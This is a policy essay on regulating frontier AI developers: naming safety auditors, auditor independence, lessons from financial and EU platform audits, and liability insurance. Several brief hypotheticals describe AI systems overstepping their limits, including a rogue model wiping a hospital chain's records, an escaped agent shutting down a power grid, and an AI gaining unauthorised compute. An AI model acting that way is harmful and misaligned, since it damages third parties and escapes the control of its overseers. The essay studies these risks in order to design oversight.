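The odd result is that the public would know the people who checked the paperwork better than the people who made the larger judgment.

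Knowing the IVO's name would also be of little use to a victim. Under the bill, nobody can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of emergency vaccines from liability, and requires clear and convincing evidence. If a rogue model destroyed a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the IVO. A bereaved family could not succeed if the IVO had followed the rules, even if its judgment was poor.

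There is a reasonable case for some protection, because one lost lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any auditing firm, and without protection few competent firms might apply. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but only if the auditors follow established good practice and victims still have a remedy. The bill's immunity depends on whether the IVO held a licence at the time of the assessment, and a careless IVO can hold one.

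The main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO loses its independence from the industry, departs seriously from its plan, or approves models that turn out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it found the problem and recommended a good fix that the developer failed to make. This gives it a strong reason to record problems. The section also forbids IVOs from knowingly making false statements, but its fines apply only to developers.

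### The newer bills and the White House accord

The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act still rely on IVOs. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover whether developers would have to publish an IVO's name, and the answer could easily change as the bills move through Congress. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators instead, so a register of private auditors would have less to record.

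The White House accord has the nearest deadline, since its six signatories have promised to engage outside auditors before the end of 2026. In the statement CNA reported, the companies did not promise to publish the auditors' names or findings. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing of models than checking whether a company keeps its promises, although a company could have its auditor do both.

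The accord's auditors may also fall outside California's registry, which covers only audits that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer that wants credit for keeping its word on 31 December can easily get it by naming the audit firm and publishing the terms of its hiring.

### Hard cases

A register would need rules for situations in which it is unclear whose name belongs in the entry.

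An IVO that is good at judging company governance but has no biologists might hire a specialist laboratory to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act allows this, but keeps the IVO responsible for the whole assessment and holds the laboratory to the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. The government would learn of planned subcontractors from the IVO's licence application, but the assessment report does not have to name them. The public could therefore see only the IVO's name on a finding that depended entirely on the laboratory's experiment.

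Brundage and colleagues also see subcontracting as a way to supply expertise that a single auditing organisation lacks. A sensible entry would name the IVO as the responsible party and list each subcontractor with the part it did. The compliance audit comes closer to this, since its list of "personnel involved in the audit" could reasonably include a subcontractor's staff.

Government officials who test a model for dangerous abilities are outsiders and may be better informed than any private firm, but a test of one model does not show whether the developer follows its framework. If a developer could enter "tested by the Commerce Department" as its safety auditor, readers might think the government had found the whole company safe. The register should have a separate field for what the government tested and when. Officials may resist disclosing even that. The Trump administration already faces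 criticism for keeping the details of its voluntary testing scheme private, according to MLex (2026).

When a government agency does the audit, there is less need to publish the individual official's name. A private auditor's name lets readers look for financial ties to the developer, but a government employee is already subject to public ethics rules and may face harassment if named. The agency's name, and a way to question its work through Congress or the courts, would be enough for most purposes.

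The hardest case is an auditor that a developer dismisses. An auditor might tell a developer that its draft report will be damning, and the developer might then end the contract and hire a second firm that writes a more favorable report. The FRONTIER Act's publication duty for compliance audits begins when the developer receives the report, while the duty in New York's bill begins when the verifier completes it. If the first auditor never finishes its report, there is no report from that auditor to publish, and neither text requires the developer to disclose the dismissal.

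An IVO has more ways to raise concerns, because it sends its reports directly to the Under Secretary and can refer violations to the Attorney General. But the FRONTIER Act has no clause restricting the dismissal of an IVO either, so a developer could replace its IVO before the next six-monthly report was due.

Yearly reports that name the auditor would show readers that a developer had changed auditors, but not why. Listed companies in the United States must already tell the SEC when they change their financial auditor and whether the two had disagreed. The same rule would work for safety auditors. A register could also keep former auditors on file for five years, as New York will do with former owners of private developers, and let a dismissed auditor add a short statement. That statement would need legal protection, because developers may impose confidentiality terms that could otherwise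 prevent the auditor from making it.

### Can an auditor be independent of a company that pays it?

In all the schemes that use private auditors, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient this year, and a developer can look for the firm most likely to approve. Legislators justify outside audits by arguing that companies should not grade their own homework, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, put it in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Outside audits do not fully solve that problem when the developer hires the auditor.

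The shortage of clients makes this problem worse. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can risk losing one. If three IVOs shared five very large developers, an IVO with two of them would lose about half its income from these clients when one left, and both the IVO and the developer would know this.

Developers also have reasons to want a mild report. Cooley warns clients that an audit could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence against them in court, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is fair legal advice, but it also means that a developer may prefer an auditor who puts little in writing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California auditing laws, according to MLex. That suggests they do not see these audits as much of a threat, though they may just think that honest audits would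 help them.

One common response is to ban payment that depends on the audit's result. New York's bill does this, and so does the FRONTIER Act for compliance audits, though the Act leaves conflicts of interest for IVOs to regulations. Such a ban stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still withhold the next contract without giving a reason, and that contract may be worth more than a bonus.

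Accreditation is a stronger reply. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted IVOs, argues that the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. An auditor that could lose a valuable licence should be harder for developers to pressure. But a verifier that accepts weak safeguards looks as good as a strict one until something goes wrong, and catastrophes are rare. Until then, competition may even favour the lenient verifier, since developers choose their verifiers. Licensing probably works best against verifiers that are incompetent or ignore their own procedures, because inspectors can catch them without waiting for a disaster.

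The weakest protection so far is against auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may audit it less strictly, and AI companies can pay far more than an auditing firm. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version that became law bars this only while the individual is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the developer as soon as that work ends.

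The law is stricter about people moving from developers to auditing firms. An auditing firm may not assign someone who had a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. New York's bill would let the state office impose a cooling-off period on departing auditors but doesn't require one. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

If published reports list the audit staff every year, anyone can check how many later join the developer, even without a cooling-off rule. A series of such moves would embarrass both companies, but a register entry that named only the audit firm would hide them.

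None of these measures changes who pays the auditors. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at organisations that test models for developers, want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and recommend standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable one. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms.

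The regulator could also choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so a levy would not be hard to set up. But the government would need enough expertise to choose well, and a hostile administration could pick a lenient auditor for its friends or a harsh one for its critics.

The July bill takes a smaller step in that direction. The Under Secretary may at any time order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and may direct the order to a licensed IVO instead of the developer. A few randomly chosen repeat assessments a year would make a lenient IVO much easier to catch.

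## What happened when auditors had to be named: company accounts and online platforms

Anyone can look up which firm audited a listed American company's accounts, which partner led the work, and whether the company has recently changed auditors. Accounting researchers have tested for more than a decade whether this openness improves audits. In Europe, the largest online platforms have published yearly audits since late 2024. Those audits check whether a platform obeys a law, so they are closer than financial audits to the AI safety audits that Illinois will require. Researchers have studied them much less, however.

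### How American company audits became public

An auditor of accounts checks whether a company's financial statements follow agreed accounting rules. The American profession largely policed itself until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. The act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and no firm may audit a listed company without registering with it. The board knows from its register which firms to inspect, and it can revoke a firm's registration. Registered firms must also report their audit clients every year, which auditors on California's new AI registry will not have to do.

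The firm's name was only a rough guide to audit quality. The board's inspectors found that quality varied between partners in the same firm, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). Shareholders often vote on the choice of auditor, but they rarely knew which partner was in charge. In 2009 the board raised the idea of having the lead partner personally sign each audit report. Investor groups liked it, but the large accounting firms argued that a signature would expose partners to lawsuits without making them more careful, since partners already answered to their own firms, the board and the courts. The board eventually compromised by requiring firms to name the lead partner in a separate filing, Form AP, which has applied to every listed company's audit since 31 January 2017.

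Form AP gives the audit partner's full name and a ten-digit number. A partner who moves to another firm gets a new number, but the new firm must also list the old ones, so changing employers does not hide a bad record. The form also names every other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the audit hours. The audit firm normally has 35 days to file after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing, and it cannot ask the PCAOB to keep the information confidential. The PCAOB publishes the forms in AuditorSearch, a free database that users can search by partner or company. In one sweep, it sanctioned four firms that had filed no forms, and all four then filed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Four Accounting Firms for Failing to File Form APs*.

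An older SEC rule, dating from the 1970s, requires listed companies to announce a change of auditor, now within four business days. The company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, and describe any serious disagreement in the previous two years over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It must also ask the outgoing auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. The SEC wanted to deter "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept what the last one refused.

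The rule doesn't require the company to give its reason for the change. If the company drops an auditor before an argument becomes serious, it has no disagreement to report. Even so, readers learn of the change within days and know that the old auditor had a chance to object.

### Did naming the partner improve audits?

Audit partners in Britain have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year of signatures with the period before, and compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and other European countries.

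Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they looked for signs of it. One is the size of a company's abnormal accruals, the part of its profit that depends on estimates and timing and that its business does not explain. Managers can use these to make results look better, and a good auditor should stop them. Abnormal accruals fell after the signature rule. Fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that they might have manipulated their figures to meet, and auditors expressed formal reservations about more accounts. Audit fees rose by a statistically significant but small 0.2%, from about $475,900 to $477,000.

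The timing makes the result hard to interpret, because Britain introduced other audit and reporting rules at the same time and the study period includes the financial crisis. The Netherlands also introduced partner signatures, and a study of Dutch audits found no significant change in quality, according to the SEC's notice.

The first American results also looked encouraging. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of Form AP and that auditors finished sooner. But comparing one year with the next cannot separate the form's effect from everything else that affected American companies in 2017.

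In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) used comparison groups to address this problem. Li also worked on the British study. They compared the audits of companies whose auditors signed their reports between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies' audits a year earlier. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Several signs of quality improved on this simple comparison, much as Burke and colleagues had found.

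The researchers then looked at two groups of companies that the new form should not have affected. One group had already named the lead partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted the recording or transcript online. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies and found 167 that had done this in 2016. The other group had audit reports dated in the seven months before the rule took effect. If the form made partners more careful, audits with newly named partners should have improved more than audits in either group.

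The only improvement across nine measures was that companies with newly named partners became quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts. Their audit fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise significantly compared with the other comparison group or a third group of British companies.

Because a small sample can lead a study to miss a real effect, Cunningham and colleagues also checked how large an effect theirs could have missed. The British study had measured a fall of 0.041 in abnormal accruals. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the largest fall consistent with the American data, at 95% confidence, was 0.019. So if Form AP reduced abnormal accruals at all, the reduction was probably less than half of what the British signature appeared to produce.

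They suggested two reasons for the weak result. The threat of lawsuits and inspections may already have made American partners about as careful as fear could make them. The form may also have less psychological effect than a signature, because somebody else can fill it in weeks later.

Canada's rules made it possible to test both ideas. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to print a permit number in their reports, which identified the partner indirectly. Auditors of Canadian companies also listed in the United States later had to file Form AP, and auditors of the remaining listed companies had to name the partner in the report itself. The three rules took effect at different times for different companies, so Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, could compare Canadian companies under a new rule with those not yet under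 it. They used eight measures of quality and also studied the Quebec rule over the long term.

Only three of their 32 results were statistically significant. All three pointed to better audits, but one or two of 32 would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance. Printing the name in the report did not work noticeably better than the indirect methods, and no benefit appeared over a longer period. Canadian auditors also face less pressure from lawsuits and inspections than American ones, so there should have been more room for improvement.

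The Canadian study suggests that the British result reflects the period studied more than an effect of signing. It also weakens the argument that the PCAOB lost the benefit of naming by requiring a form instead of a signature. Neither study rules out a small effect, or one limited to certain companies. Cunningham and colleagues found some signs that abnormal accruals fell where clients had weak internal controls or faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

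### Did investors use the names?

The PCAOB also hoped that investors would learn which partners did poor work. Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, looked at share prices and trading around the publication of the forms during the first three years. They found little sign that investors reacted, even when the named partner was linked to accounts that a company had to correct.

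A company that discovers a significant error in its published accounts issues corrected ones, called a restatement. In *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson examined how the shares of an audit partner's other clients performed when one client announced a restatement. On average, they did 0.86 percentage points worse than the shares of other companies affected by the news, a difference of about $17 million for a company worth $2 billion. The gap was larger when the restatement was more serious, and for smaller, riskier and less profitable clients.

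The two findings are fairly consistent. Investors learn almost nothing from a partner's name on the day the form appears, because most partners have no visible record yet. The name becomes useful when something goes wrong and investors want to know what else that person approved. An experiment by Lambert, Luippold and Stefaniak is consistent with this. People were less willing to invest in a company linked to a restatement through its audit partner than in one linked only through its audit firm and industry.

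Investors may be right to worry. Research summarised in the SEC's notice found that in Taiwan, where partners' names were already public, a recent restatement by one of a partner's clients was associated with a higher chance that another client's current accounts were wrong. But a falling share price hurts the partner's other clients, which may have done nothing wrong, and nobody has shown that it improves the partner's next audit. Aobdia advises the PCAOB and was once a research fellow there, so he has some connection to the rule he is assessing.

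The evidence for inspecting auditors is more convincing than the evidence for naming them. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under PCAOB oversight at different times. They found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, which suggests they trusted the numbers more. Inspectors go through an auditor's files, which readers of AuditorSearch cannot do.

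Naming auditors may even have drawbacks. In the theoretical model that Deng, Kim and Ye present in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, published names help rival employers spot the best partners. Audit firms respond by assigning partners to less suitable clients, to keep the good ones from becoming too visible. This is a prediction, not an observation, but it could come true in AI safety auditing, since the developers under audit are themselves eager to hire the few people with the right skills.

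### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers illegal content, advertising, the protection of children and the wider risks online services create. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with each of its duties under the law. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counted 178 such duties in the first round.

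Large accounting and consulting firms carry out most of the audits. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars an auditor that has recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit. An auditor must also stop after ten consecutive years with the same platform and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. These rules limit the ties between auditor and platform, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as an AI developer would.

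The published report must name the auditing firm, declare the firm's interests, describe its methods and list the outside parties it consulted. It ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will follow them or why it won't. The platform can remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the full report, whereas in Illinois the Attorney General will get only the redacted copy.

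Each platform publishes its own reports, so readers have to collect them site by site or find a list someone else has compiled, such as the one DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* mentions. These reports are company disclosures and don't form a register by the definition used for taxis and AI developers.

According to KPMG, an accounting firm that sells this kind of work, 19 services published their first audits in late 2024, and 18 of them received a negative result. Failing one duty out of 178 is enough for a negative result, but auditors were evidently willing to report at least some failures by the companies paying them, rather than approve everything. In the second round, published in November 2025, duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's later analysis of 21 platforms and two search engines.

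Researchers have criticized how the auditors reached their conclusions. Zornetta (2026) examined the 19 first reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures about themselves. Auditors of different platforms have also checked the same duties inconsistently. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms. If a law requires "timely" action on complaints and the platform defines that as two weeks, the auditor can find that the platform met its own target without assessing whether two weeks is soon enough.

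X, formerly Twitter, first used FTI Consulting as its auditor. FTI was more critical than the other auditors, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking several of its duties.

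By then, X belonged to xAI, which develops the Grok AI models and is now part of SpaceX. Any firm SpaceX hires as its safety auditor under the White House accord can read about what happened to FTI.

Outsiders noticed the change of auditor because the reports state each year who did the audit. But X did not have to explain the change, and FTI had no formal chance to reply, which a financial auditor of a listed American company would have had.

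### What carries over to AI safety audits

The duty to announce a change of auditor would be the easiest to apply to AI safety audits. It requires only two dates, two names and a letter, so it doesn't depend on an agreed method for measuring risk or a long record of past audits. Anthropic, whose shares have traded on a stock exchange since November 2026, must tell the SEC if it replaces the firm that audits its accounts, but not if it replaces a firm that audits its safety. A rule for safety auditors should also cover private developers, and it should require a reason for the change, which the SEC's rule does not.

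Form AP's numbering system would also work, with one change. The form leaves out specialists the audit firm hires from outside, which makes sense for, say, a property valuer. But a safety auditor might depend on an outside laboratory for its most important finding. The European rule, which requires the report to list the outside parties the auditor consulted, is a better model for that case.

Other parts of the accounting system have no equivalent in AI. Accounting rules are detailed and old enough that a company restating its accounts is publicly admitting that the earlier figures were wrong, and usually that the auditor missed it. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an audit of compliance with one could repeat the problem that researchers found in Europe, with the result depending on the company's own benchmarks. An auditor who judges whether the safeguards are adequate would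 avoid that problem, but no agreed standard exists to show later that the judgment was wrong.

Investors alone are also the wrong audience. Shareholders read audit reports because false accounts could cost them money. If an AI model causes a disaster, most of the losses may fall on people who own no shares, and the share price reflects only what the company stands to lose. Regulators, journalists, insurers and researchers are more important readers, and they were the ones paying attention in the case of X.

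The number of clients also affects how quickly a careless audit firm gets a bad reputation. Aobdia and colleagues could study restatements because American companies issue many of them and audit firms have many clients. Suppose a firm misses a serious problem at one client in fifty each year. With 500 clients, it misses ten a year and soon becomes known for it. With three AI developers as clients, it misses one about every seventeen years, and the people responsible may have left long before anyone finds out.

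Even frequent errors take time to surface. Cunningham and colleagues found that an average of 786 days, more than two years, passed between the start of a period with wrong accounts and the announcement of the restatement. In that time, a frontier developer may release several generations of models.

Smaller failures could supply some of the missing evidence. Some of the safety incidents that developers report to state authorities will probably involve safeguards that an auditor had recently checked. California's public summary will be anonymised, so readers could not match an incident to an audit even if they knew every auditor's name, but state officials could. The PCAOB already does something similar when it uses a partner's record to help decide which audits to inspect.

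## Naming the insurer and the amount of cover

Several writers have proposed laws that would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm the policyholder causes to others. But the state laws and federal bills don't seem to make developers name their insurers, and neither do the model bills that campaigners have written for state legislatures.

The toughest of those come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would apply when a model killed at least 100 people, badly injured 500, seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their business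 customers. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or otherwise have the money to pay victims. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would let victims sue over a defective model much as they can over a defective car, has no insurance clause either. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes these harms as too large for any insurer to absorb, which may be why it left insurance out. Even partial cover, though, would give victims something to collect if a developer went bankrupt.

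Baker Botts's summary of Anthropic's draft federal bill mentions no duty to insure. The FRONTIER Act would need an amendment to connect it to insurance, according to Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would instead limit developers' liability for critical harms if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). New York may be able to create a record of insurers soonest, because its new office seems able to ask for more information than the statute lists.

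A liability insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others close to the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But few precedents settle whether the developer or the user must pay for harm caused by a rogue AI agent, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A developer could therefore have a large policy that pays a victim nothing because a court holds someone else responsible.

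### What cover developers can buy

Most companies that build or use AI still rely on ordinary business policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Many of these neither explicitly cover nor exclude losses that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in that category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

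Insurers are now preparing to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI damage from corporate policies. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so, according to press reports cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that year and is considering others for AI agents. Insurers with permission to exclude AI damage may not do so. AIG, for instance, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

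A few specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI before it will insure them. Startups including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are competing to assess and price the risk.

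These amounts are small compared with what a frontier developer could owe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds, as CSIS notes. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Small policies also appeal to developers because they reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to bear some of it. That reassurance is partly justified, but on a public register a $50 million policy could make a company look adequately insured when its models could cause $50 billion in damage.

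### What a useful entry would contain

A useful entry would therefore need to give the policy's terms as well as the insurer's name. The table shows what an imaginary developer might file.

| Field | Sample entry | What the insurer's name alone would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Northgate Insurance, which the developer does not own | The "insurer" may be the developer's own subsidiary |
| Limit of cover | $300 million a year, $50 million per claim | One accident may use only a small part of the total |
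| Exclusions | War, nuclear and radiological harm, failure of critical infrastructure | The policy may not cover the worst accidents |
| Term | Claims that victims make during 2027 | Cover may end before victims sue |
| Developer's share | First $25 million of each claim | The developer may have nothing at stake, or a great deal |

Suppose that in November 2027 one of the developer's agents wipes a hospital chain's records, causing $200 million in losses. The chain sues before the end of the year and wins. The developer pays the first $25 million, Northgate pays the next $50 million, and the developer is liable for the remaining $125 million. If the agent's error hit fifty separate hospitals, they might have to share the same $50 million, because insurers normally apply the per-claim limit to the underlying error, however many lawsuits follow.

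If the hospitals sue in January 2028, the policy pays nothing, although the accident happened while it was in force, because it is a "claims-made" policy. An "occurrence" policy covers accidents that happen during its term, whenever the victim sues. A register should state which type the developer has and keep old entries, so that a victim who discovers the harm years later can find the right insurer.

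Northgate might also argue that a hospital network is critical infrastructure and refuse to pay at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says existing policies almost certainly exclude critical infrastructure failure, war-like acts and nuclear or radiological harm. Several of those exclusions overlap with the definition of catastrophic risk in state law. A developer could therefore publish a famous insurer's policy that covers almost none of the harms the safety laws address.

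Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that exists to insure its parent, as Google and Microsoft do. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but a victim who finds one named in the register learns only that the company has promised to pay claims against it. The register should show when a developer and its insurer are under common ownership and, ideally, how much money the captive holds. It should also show when a policy's limit is shared with other parts of the business. If SpaceX bought one policy for both its rockets and its AI models, a launch accident could use up the cover before a victim of the AI made a claim.

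If a register publishes the limit, lawyers may treat it as a target, and criminals could use the limit on a developer's ransom insurance to decide how much to demand. Trout discusses a similar worry about kidnap insurance, where some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning the policies may have reduced kidnappings. So a register should list only insurance against harm to others and leave out ransom policies. Lawyers' use of the limit is a smaller problem, since plaintiffs in American federal courts can already obtain a defendant's insurance policy soon after suing.

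Readers will struggle to judge exclusions from policy wording, but a state office could borrow a simpler method from the US terrorism insurance programme. Each year, according to an essay in AI Frontiers, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses. The state office could ask each AI developer's insurer what it would pay if, say, an escaped agent shut down a regional power grid for a week. A journalist could understand the answer, which might be zero, without reading the contract.

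### Why a developer may be too small to fear the damage it can do

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. According to Lawfare, this leaves victims partly unpaid and leads the company to take too little care, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. It could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year on better security and testing. Lowering the chance by 1 in 2,000 would save society an average of $250 million a year ($500 billion ÷ 2,000), so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only the $100 billion it has, so it would save just $50 million a year on average. A developer that cared only about money would not spend the $100 million.

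Suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance that starts to pay once its own assets are gone. If the insurer prices the risk accurately, the premium falls by 1/2,000 of the amount of cover when the developer takes more care.

| Cover on top of the developer's assets | Yearly saving on premium | Total yearly saving from care | Does $100 million of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | No |
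| $300 million | $150,000 | $50.15 million | No |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $60 million | No |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $400 billion | $200 million | $250 million | Yes |

The $20 billion row matters because Trout estimates that this is about the most cover any company has, even with several policies combined. The break-even point is five times that amount. At OpenAI's reported level of cover, insurance would add about $150,000 a year to the reward for spending $100 million.

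The table also assumes that the insurer charges less when the developer takes more care. If the insurer bases the premium on the developer's revenue instead, taking care saves nothing on the premium, however large the policy, and the developer is back at $50 million. Cover can even make things worse, because an uninsured developer would pay the whole bill for a $10 billion accident, while one with full cover and a premium unrelated to its behaviour would have little financial reason to prevent it. This problem, called moral hazard, is why the register should include the share of each loss that the developer keeps.

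Real developers differ from the one in the example. Trout argued in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI startups but would not trouble Google or Microsoft. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when it went public. A company of that size has a lot to lose, and if a disaster destroyed it, its owners would lose their whole stake whether the money went to victims or the share price collapsed.

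That weakens the argument that Anthropic needs insurance to make it careful, but it doesn't help victims as much. Most of a developer's value consists of investors' expectations of future profit, its software, and staff who can leave. After a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, a court might find much less than $1.75 trillion to seize. Some losses would exceed even the full $1.75 trillion. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

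Trout concludes that developers take too little care less because of judgment-proofness than because of the race for customers, rivals' ability to copy safety discoveries for free, and founders' overconfidence about rare disasters. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an appeal to intuition, but the table supports it, since another $20 billion changes the sums only slightly.

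### Proposals for larger cover

Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would have insurers replace the auditors that developers choose and pay. The government would set a minimum amount of cover. Insurers would inspect developers, set premiums and require fixes as a condition of cover. An auditor that passes a dangerous developer may lose its reputation, but an insurer would also have to pay the claims. Policies would last a year, and insurers would reassess a developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights.

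Weil's proposal comes closest to a public record of insurance. Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones. There is some precedent, since insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. The disclosure is meant for risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil accepts that an insurer can be judgment-proof too, because a loss far beyond its limit costs it no more than a loss at the limit. An insurer with $50 million at stake has an incentive to investigate in proportion to that amount.

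Other proposals would have the government help cover those larger losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against extreme events. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb. Taxpayers would then carry some of the developers' risk. Unless the government charged riskier developers more, its share of the cover would help victims get paid but do little to encourage developers to be careful.

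Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return unless a defined disaster occurred. In that case, the investors would lose their money, which would go to cover the damage. The trigger could be a court judgment, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, which is faster but harder to define well.

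The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14% a year for taking the risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would pay for only 1% of the disaster in the worked example.

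High prices could reward developers more for reducing risk. If investors always charged five to seven times the expected loss, a developer that halved its risk would save five to seven times as much as it would if the price equalled the expected loss. In the example, care would break even at about $14 billion to $20 billion of cover instead of $100 billion. Investors would have to notice the improvement, however, and for that the proposal relies on an independent safety index that does not exist yet. Developers would also have to publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits, which might be worth more to the public than the money.

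Developers could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, which would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, where Trout works, so all three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different scheme, in which frontier developers would share liability for a catastrophe that any of them caused.

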